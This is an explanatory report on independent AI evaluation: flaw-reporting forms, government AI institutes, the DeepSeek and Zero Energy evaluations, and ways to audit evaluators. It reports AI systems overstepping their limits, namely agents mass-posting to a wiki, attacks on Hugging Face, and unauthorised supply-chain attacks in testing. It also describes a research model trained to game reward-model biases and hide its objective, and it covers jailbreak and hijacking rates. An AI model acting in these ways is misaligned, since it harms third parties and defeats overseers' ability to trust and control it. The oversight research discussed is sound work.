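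The next year, some of the same researchers built the form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. The existing forms had between seven and 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but not its exact version or how the person had accessed it, details a developer may need to find the problem. The survey found little sign that developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors.

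FLARE-AI requires answers to only six questions, with up to 30 fields for people who want to say more. It produces one machine-readable report, which the person who found the flaw can send to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers who had real flaws to report, but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

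By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report, so there is no central store of unfixed flaws for someone to steal. But a developer can ignore a report without leaving a public trace, unless the finder also sends it to a database that publishes it. CVE's most valuable feature for a sceptic is the power to overrule a vendor within days, which a reporting form can't provide. The coordinating centre could provide it if it also assigned names to flaws and had the authority to publish a record when a developer refused or failed to reply.

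### Who decides what counts as an incident?

A flaw is a weakness that could cause harm, while an incident is an event that has already happened. Standard forms exist for incidents too. For instance, the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* has 29 criteria. Deciding which events developers must report is harder than standardising the form.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), which represents developers, wants mandatory reports for a clearly defined set of incidents and thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and early warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board. This was at most an early warning, yet it gave the company one of its best chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July. A regulator could still be overwhelmed by trivial reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose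 AI* (2025) examines how nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries handle such questions, including how to treat near misses.

In September 2026 OpenAI promised its own voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, after outsiders exposed an incident it had kept quiet. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. People had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous decade. Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history.

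OpenAI said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents and promised a framework within weeks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. The company had already signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category.

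A voluntary framework would help if OpenAI listed in advance the kinds of event it would report and how soon, because outsiders could then tell if it broke that commitment. But OpenAI would still decide whether a particular event qualified. Like a vendor under CVE, it would make the first decision, but nobody else would make a second. A good test of any such framework is whether it would have made OpenAI disclose the wiki incident before the Nightingale Collective did. OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory safety rules that include clear incident reporting, which could provide the outside authority its own framework lacks.

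### What counts as one flaw in a model?

CVE counts flaws separately if a vendor could fix them independently. If two products share the same faulty code, they share a number. This rule can be hard to apply even to ordinary software. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* compares two flaws related to HTTP/2, a standard way for browsers and websites to communicate. One got a single number, while the other got dozens, for the separate products it affected.

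The rule is much harder to apply to a model. Suppose two differently worded prompts both get a model to explain how to make a poison. Nobody can point to a faulty line of code behind either answer. The developer may learn whether there are one or two flaws only by training the model to refuse the first prompt and then checking whether it also refuses the second. If the first prompt also works on three rival models, CVE's rules would suggest four numbers because the models share no code, although a tester would probably think of it as one trick.

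It would be better to name the trick and the affected models separately. Software security already does something like this, with one list for general types of weakness and another for particular cases. The record for each model could define the flaw by a test, such as "this version gives a usable answer to at least 5% of these 40 prompts". Everyone could then measure the flaw in the same way, even if they disagreed about whether 5% is alarming.

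### Can anyone confirm the fix?

Fixes raise a similar problem, because a model may give different answers to the same prompt. If an evaluator tries a jailbreak 100 times after a fix and it fails every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 failures in a row, and even that would cover only one wording of the prompt.

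A developer could also block the reported wordings without fixing the behaviour. An evaluator can check for this by writing 40 versions of the prompt, sending the developer 20 and keeping the rest secret. If the success rate falls from 30% to zero on the 20 the developer received but only to 25% on the secret ones, the developer has fixed very little.

Even a real fix may not survive the next round of training. CVE records can list a product as "unknown" until somebody has checked it, and an AI register could do the same for each new version of a model.

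## What can government AI institutes do that private evaluators cannot?

The government agency that funds CVE doesn't own the software CVE lists. Several governments now similarly fund and run tests of AI models they don't own. Their evaluators are public employees who answer to ministers instead of developers or foundations.

Three of these bodies matter most. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026, to reflect President Trump's preferred term for AI. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act.

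| | AISI (UK) | CAISI, now CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI | Be industry's main contact in government, test for demonstrable security risks, compare American and foreign models | Enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and promote AI in Europe |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80 million | $10 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
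| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A "tiny" division with no permanent head | More than 125 in 2025, across all its tasks |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory in some cases, but mainly for models on the European market |
| Publication | Frequent | Had stopped by August 2026 | No duty to publish evaluations in the draft rules |

### What a government can add

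Public funding lets an evaluator operate without money from developers or their investors, but the United States provides very little of it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Donors committed seven times the US centre's budget to METR in six months.

Governments also know things that private evaluators don't. AISI explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that working out how a model could lead to harm often takes highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them. Suppose that would-be attackers usually fail at one step in growing a pathogen. Testing whether a model helps with that step would be far more useful than a general biology quiz, but knowing which step to test may require access to intelligence. Sceptics without that access can't check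 the choice.

Governments can pay others to do some of the testing. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* considers contractors and grants to outside groups, and AISI already funds METR. It would make sense to keep government staff for the tests that need secret information and pay others to build the rest in public.

The third advantage is legal power, and so far only the EU has much of it. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents leave compliance unclear or when the Commission is investigating a serious risk from one of the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

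The Commission's draft rules, published in March 2026, define access to include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the machines that host it, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees (Uuk, 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*). The Commission could also make a developer switch off any logging that would let the developer follow the tests. No private evaluator has terms like these. Even at Anthropic, METR worked under an agreement that let the company refuse individual requests.

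Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed these powers. But the draft does not provide for publishing evaluation findings. It is also lax about experts' ties to developers. The Commission must consider an expert's formal links with them over the previous 12 months, but the expert need not declare conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, restricts experts who worked for a drug company in the past three years.

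Uuk proposes a compromise. Evaluators could come straight from an AI company until August 2028, because there are too few qualified candidates, but they could not join one for 12 months after leaving the role. The second rule would have prevented the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic from moving there straight away.

The AI Act is also limited mainly to models on the European market. A prototype that an American company uses only internally, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, is probably out of the Commission's reach.

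### What the laws require of developers

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them but doesn't require outside evaluators. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test such models, with two exceptions. A developer can go without external evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint one. The second exception could apply often because there are so few evaluators.

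The code also asks signatories to give some independent evaluators free access after a model's release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. Meta declined to sign when the code came out in 2025. Meta must still obey the Act, but it can show that it does in another way.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none could apparently comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident and sets up an office to oversee developers. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers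 to hire an outside auditor.

These state laws mostly show whether an evaluation took place, which helps readers interpret a missing report. But none of them sends a government evaluator into a company.

### New names and new ministers

On February 14, 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services.

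The minister had said that the institute's work would not change, and its publications suggest that this was largely accurate. AISI has since released studies on topics that a sceptic might have expected it to drop in favour of weapons and hacking: whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people and how readily they flatter their users. However, the publications don't show which projects it turned down.

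In June 2025 the American institute also lost "safety" from its name. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complaining that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Carvao (2025) read the change as a move from safety to secure innovation. An advocacy group cited in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* was more hopeful that the core mission would continue under the new name.

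Both readings have some support. The centre continued to test models for dangerous abilities. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now also gives it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and of helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. That mandate gives the centre a declared interest in how American models compare with foreign ones.

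Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 a new director, Collin Burns, left within a week. Officials reportedly pushed Burns out for having worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). Keeping a developer's former staff out of such a job is defensible, but only as a rule that covers every developer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST was to fill in (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and in November there was still no permanent replacement.

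In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gives the official reason as poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Others feared that the White House would alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry.

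That fear is hard to test because the centre has stopped publishing. Congress began asking why in August. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month, but had still not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for information and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

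There may be good reasons to keep some test questions secret, but the case for keeping the rules of a voluntary scheme secret seems much weaker. Attackers would learn little from the rules, and everybody else needs them to judge the results.

### The DeepSeek report

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly published evaluations of unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Since the American centre was first renamed, its best-known assessments have all been of Chinese models. The first and most disputed, dated September 30, 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results.

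| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best at similar performance |
| Hijacking (an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in its work) | 12 times as likely with DeepSeek's most secure model as with American frontier models |
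| Jailbreaking with a common technique | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, American models 8% |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones |

Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre had been directed to evaluate Chinese models under Trump's AI Action Plan, so politicians chose the subject of the evaluation as well as the language used to announce its results. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, accused NIST of demonising DeepSeek and objected that the report had shown no backdoor or spyware in models that people can run on their own computers.

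That objection is fair to Lutnick's language but doesn't touch the measurements. A model can be easy to hijack without anyone having sabotaged it.

The choice of comparisons is a more serious problem. The headline said that DeepSeek lagged behind American models on cost, but the evidence was that *one* American model was cheaper. Another of the four, Opus 4, had a list price of $75 per million output tokens, about 45 times DeepSeek V3.1's $1.68. The price comparison was also out of date by the time the report came out, because the day before, DeepSeek had released a new version and cut its prices by more than half. A job that had cost $100 with the old DeepSeek model and $65 with the American one would now cost less than $50 with DeepSeek, if the new version needed about as many tokens.

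The jailbreaking result is stronger, because outsiders had already found much the same thing. In January 2025 researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1, and every one succeeded. But 96% also succeeded against an American model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. CAISI's 94% figure for DeepSeek is therefore believable, but the claim that DeepSeek is "far more susceptible than U.S. models" depends on which American models are in the comparison.

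The hijacking figure is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Twelve times as likely could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email would want to know which. Testing for political narratives requires somebody to decide which statements are misleading. An American agency's list of Chinese falsehoods will not persuade a reader who distrusts both governments unless the agency publishes its questions and also tests for American falsehoods.

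A sceptic can check much of this. DeepSeek released its models for download, so anyone with enough hardware can rerun the public benchmarks and try the jailbreak. Outsiders cannot rerun the private benchmarks, which can change the overall assessment considerably, as they did when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

| Software engineering test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
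| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (private, built by CAISI) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 34 behind on the private one, PortBench. Perhaps DeepSeek's model had seen the public problems in training, or its makers had tuned it for that kind of problem. PortBench might also be harder in ways that suit OpenAI's model, since Opus 4.6 lost 19 points as well. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing PortBench. CAISI also used a second held-out test, from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, which gives sceptics more reason to trust the result than a test the government wrote itself, because another organisation runs it.

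British evaluators have studied the same question without the rhetoric. In July 2026 AISI reported that two leading open models, one of them DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps. A lag measured in months is just as useful to a minister worried about China, and readers can accept it without accepting a claim about dominance. The two institutes also tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together that month, so they seem to differ mainly in who writes their announcements.

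### The British cyber range

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest *cyber range* (a simulated network for a model to attack). AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre when building its recent ranges. Zero Energy has stronger defences than the range that a model first beat in April, and nobody deliberately planted a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

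GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI disclosed that OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly points out that the result does not mean a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. A sceptic should ask about the setup mistake, because the other two conditions were reasonable choices for measuring a model's full ability. The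 obvious remedy is to fix the mistake and run the test again.

AISI considered its result consistent with a rating of "Critical" under OpenAI's own threshold. That level covers models that can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal. The result was less unwelcome to OpenAI than it might seem, because the company had said before GPT-6 Astra's release that it could not rule out that level.

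An earlier finding was much more awkward for OpenAI because it contradicted a claim the company was using to promote GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had praised the model for "respecting task boundaries", as quoted by Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. On September 28, AISI reported that in simulations the model attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's previous models did.

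OpenAI could have responded by withholding its next model, but evidently didn't, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off within about two months. One case doesn't prove that voluntary access is safe, but it is better evidence than a promise not to retaliate.

AISI has also published bad news about itself. During one of its cyber tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute issued an incident report, then an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and described the security changes it had made. An institute that wanted only to look good would have had reason to withhold this information, although a very serious incident might have become public anyway.

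The main weakness of the Zero Energy result is that outsiders can't repeat it, because they have neither the range nor the version of the model without safeguards. The published results also cover only OpenAI models, so readers can't compare developers. AISI says it expects to test other companies' models. It should then name any developer that refuses, because the scheme is voluntary and refusals could otherwise go unnoticed.

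### A government that is also a customer

Governments buy AI as well as testing it. NIST notes that the American centre has agreed to help evaluate models for USAi, a federal purchasing programme. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a British government team that is trying out frontier models for defending public networks.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because a buyer usually wants to know what is wrong with a product, as Ross Anderson's criticism of vendor-paid testing implied. The problem arises after the purchase, when a bad report would embarrass the minister who signed the contract.

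The worse conflict of interest is that the department housing the American centre is responsible for helping American companies sell abroad. The department can also hurt those companies. In June 2026 it used export controls that effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from the market. It lifted the ban at the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. Even if the officials acted properly, a developer in that position might be reluctant to show the department's evaluators anything it didn't have to.

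### Would distance from ministers help?

Governments already publish some unwelcome facts through bodies that ministers do not run. Britain's statistics authority reports to Parliament, and the Office for National Statistics announces its release dates in advance. Ministers used to see its figures a day before the public, but that ended in 2017. They must put their comments in a separate document.

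These rules would have left CAISI's DeepSeek measurements intact and put Lutnick's speech on another page. A calendar would do more, because if the centre had listed its evaluations with planned publication dates, the public would have noticed the first missing report in the summer of 2026 and officials would have had to explain it.

Accident investigators can obtain evidence that a company would like to withhold, a power that statisticians mostly lack. Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation in 1974, partly so that the board could criticise the department. The board can issue subpoenas. Aircraft makers lend it engineers, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but the board alone writes the conclusions. This arrangement would suit an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI set the scope of the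 investigation.

Legal independence only partly protects a government body from political pressure. In August 2025 Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures, although the law gave that official a four-year term. He had removed a member of the transportation board in May. But the bureau kept publishing, and its methods were public enough for outside economists to look for signs of tampering. An AI institute that kept its tests secret would be much easier to corrupt without outsiders noticing.

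A Roll Call report, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), describes a bill that would write the American centre into law and authorise its funding. This would make the centre harder to abolish, but not much harder to silence unless the law also covered publication and who can dismiss the director.

Too much distance from government could also weaken an evaluator. Huawei's overseers in Britain had influence because the government could ban the company, and AISI's findings already have some of that influence. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). An institute cut off from the rest of government, with no legal powers of its own, would have to ask developers for access much as METR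 does.

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch shows that an evaluator can be independent inside government. It is part of the Department for Transport, but the law gives its inspectors control of their investigations, the power to take evidence and a duty to publish. AISI has no equivalent guarantees. It publishes because its managers and ministers currently want it to. The American centre published too, but stopped in the summer of 2026.

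## Who checks the evaluator?

Legal guarantees, secure funding and good access make an evaluator more likely to be right, but outsiders can't use them to judge how often it is right. In many trades, people rely on reputation for that. A restaurant critic with poor taste soon loses readers, because those readers eat at the same restaurants. But readers of an AI risk assessment can seldom compare its verdict with what happened.

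Suppose a careful evaluator and a careless one each clear ten models a year. A serious accident follows 0.5% of the careful evaluator's clearances and 2% of the careless one's. After a year, the careful evaluator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the careless one has an 82% chance, so a clean record is very weak evidence that an evaluator is careful. After ten years the chances are 61% and 13%, which makes a clean record more useful evidence, but few people would want to wait that long.

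Some missed dangers never come to light, perhaps because the developer replaced the model before anyone misused it. If half of the failures stay hidden, the chances of a clean record after ten years rise to 78% and 37%. An evaluator whose warning led to better safeguards may also look alarmist because nothing bad happened. Someone therefore has to test the evaluator deliberately to learn its error rates, which determine how much its reports should change a reader's mind.

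### Planting a defect

Nobody knows how many weapons get past airport screeners, so governments send undercover testers. In 2015 ABC News reported that American testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a similar experiment by Anthropic researchers on a language model. They wrote fictional documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contained chocolate. After training on these documents, and further training that rewarded some of the biases, the model tended to do whatever it believed the graders liked, including exploiting biases that its training had never rewarded. The researchers also trained it not to admit any of this.

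Four teams who did not know the objective then had up to three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, questioned the model and used a tool that separates its internal activity into more interpretable features. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

This supports the argument for deeper access, but less strongly than it may seem. Even if access had made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the one team to fail would be the team with the least access. The training data also described the biases in plain words, which it would not do for a goal that a model picked up by accident. And because there was no clean model for comparison, the game could not show how often the teams would raise a false alarm.

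To measure both error rates, an accrediting body could send each evaluator ten unlabelled models, some with planted flaws and some without. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. At that rate, ten models would cost $3 million to $6 million per evaluator. The developer would also have to create and guard models that it had deliberately made worse.

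A relatively easy way to test an embedded evaluator would be to slip doctored records into the logs it already reads. If it found 18 of 20 doctored records, its estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. The doctored records should be spread through ordinary work, because people search harder when they know they are being tested. Somebody other than the developer should choose them, since a developer might prefer easy ones. The test would still cover only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

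### Having a second team look

As with the back-checks in Gujarat, another team could take a random sample of an AI evaluator's transcripts and judge it without seeing the original verdicts.

The share of cases on which the teams agree can be misleading. Suppose each team flags 10% of transcripts at random. They will still agree on 82% of them, mostly because both call the same transcript harmless. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the teams instead agree on 91% of transcripts, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

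Repeating one assessment in five would add about a fifth to an evaluator's costs. Getting the developer to give a second team access would probably be harder than finding the money. Back-checks also miss any mistake that both teams make and anything missing from the records. If the teams disagree about whether a risk is low, the back-check shows only that the judgement depends on who makes it, which readers should also know.

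### Giving every laboratory the same model

Chemical laboratories routinely take *proficiency tests*, in which an organiser sends each laboratory part of the same sample, such as water containing lead, and compares their measurements. To be accredited under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories must monitor their performance this way where suitable proficiency tests exist. *Accreditation* means that an outside body has judged a laboratory competent to do particular tests.

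The usual score is *z* = (*x* − *X*) ÷ *σ*, where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and *σ* is the spread the organiser considers reasonable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one below −3 or above 3 is a failure. If the accepted value for a model is 60% and *σ* is 5 points, a laboratory that reports 48% gets a score of −2.4, which is a reason to look at its methods.

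For AI, the average of all the laboratories' results would often be a poor choice for *X*. In chemistry, a high reading is as likely to be wrong as a low one. But if nine laboratories report that a model completes 60% of some hard tasks, and a tenth laboratory reports 75% with valid transcripts, the nine have probably failed to bring out the model's full ability. The organiser should compare each laboratory's result with the highest one that passes a check for cheating.

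Proficiency tests on a downloadable model would be fairly cheap to run. The government institutes' joint tests are already close to this, though they were not meant to grade anyone. But laboratories that know they are being tested may assign their best staff, and a good score would be only weak evidence that an evaluator can judge a company's safeguards.

### Scoring forecasts

Judgements about risk are easier to check if the evaluator turns some of them into forecasts. For example, it might estimate a 10% chance that within the next six months somebody will document a model disabling its own monitoring during ordinary work. Publishing such forecasts takes almost no effort, but somebody neutral should decide whether the predicted events happened.

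A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower is better. Suppose two of 20 possible events happen. An evaluator that gave all 20 a 10% chance scores 0.090. One that gave them all a 1% chance was far too confident, but its score is only slightly worse, at 0.098. A logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes more heavily, so the gap is wider, with scores of 0.33 and 0.47.

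Forecasts of real catastrophes would take far too long to score. To show with 95% confidence that catastrophes happen less than 1% of the time, an evaluator would need about 300 independent forecasts in a row with no catastrophe. A good record on smaller events is some evidence of judgement about large ones, but not proof. Since a warning may lead the developer to fix the problem, evaluators should forecast what will happen if the developer changes nothing, and the organiser should cancel the question if the developer does make changes.

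### Inspecting the auditors

In financial auditing, a separate body inspects the auditors. Congress created this body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's past audits, mainly the riskier ones, and check the work. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* explains that firms with more than 100 public companies as clients are inspected every year, and smaller firms every three years.

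The most serious findings are in Part I.A of each report, which lists audits where the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The rates for the four largest firms have varied a great deal:

| Year of inspection | Inspected Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

In 2025 the rate was 5% at Deloitte and at Ernst & Young, 9% at PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% at KPMG, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Two smaller networks, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported faults in 66% of the inspected audits of brokerage firms.

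In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) found three deficient audits among the 64 it reviewed, but it notes that a deficient audit does not mean the company's accounts were wrong. An auditor can reach the right answer without doing the work to justify it, and so can an AI evaluator. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, which gives the profession's view, adds that the audits inspectors choose may not represent a firm's work overall or allow fair comparisons between years.

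That is a reasonable warning about the exact rates, but the fall in 2025 is too big to dismiss. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of it happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Either the audits improved or the inspections became more lenient. Ellis (2026) reported that the PCAOB had new leaders and a smaller budget within the past year, amid pressure from the Trump administration for deregulation. The inspectors still found faults, failing a third of the audits they examined at two firms. But the published rates don't show which explanation is right. The board could find out by having separate staff reinspect some of the 2025 audits using the 2023 methods.

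There is better evidence that inspection itself helps. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares these auditors with those who could be inspected. Auditors who could be inspected warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began. The study was not randomised, but it suggests that the threat of inspection makes auditors more careful.

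The threat of inspection depends on surprise. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, so it could revise the files beforehand. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI inspectorate would recruit from an even smaller group, so it should choose its samples late and tell very few staff which ones it has chosen.

In its report on KPMG, the PCAOB (2026) explains that the law also bars it from publishing criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but investors who rely on the firm in the meantime don't learn about the weakness. In AI, a delay of a year can cover several generations of models.

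### Four levels of assurance

A reader also needs to know how much work went into an audit. The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose contributors include staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its public-style interface, and a little internal information | $300,000–$600,000 |
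| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial internals of several systems, safety documents, samples of logs, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

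At AAL-1 the auditor relies mostly on what the company tells it. It can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Readers could infer little from this about the company's other models.

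At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, which can expose sloppy work or cherry-picked results. It also checks that the model it examined is the one in use, which Huawei's overseers struggled to do. It would still miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic fall between these levels, since METR interviewed staff and saw internal data but did not use the unreleased models.

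An AAL-3 auditor watches training runs and major decisions as they happen, and should catch most attempts at concealment. The auditor could still miss concealment by a company that had tampered with the monitoring itself. The paper concedes that a very sceptical person would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

AAL-4 is meant for that person. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check the company's computing hardware and records, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing undeclared computing power. The paper compares this to verifying an arms treaty. It estimated that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment.

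Printing the level on every report would be an easy improvement, because it would stop readers from mistaking three weeks of prompting for an inspection of the company. But the levels describe what an auditor saw and did, not how good its judgement was. A careless auditor with AAL-3 access could still miss something that a good one would have found at AAL-1. The paper therefore also recommends accreditation, published research on the quality of audits, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB.

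### Licensed verifiers

Several American legislatures are considering a version of this. Under most of the proposals, a government would license private *independent verification organisations* to assess developers. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces one form of the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which licensed private regulators compete for developers' business.

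California has gone furthest in overseeing evaluators. Its governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The law gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for choosing verification organisations and procedures for suspending them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity as grounds for suspension. Developers don't have to hire these organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

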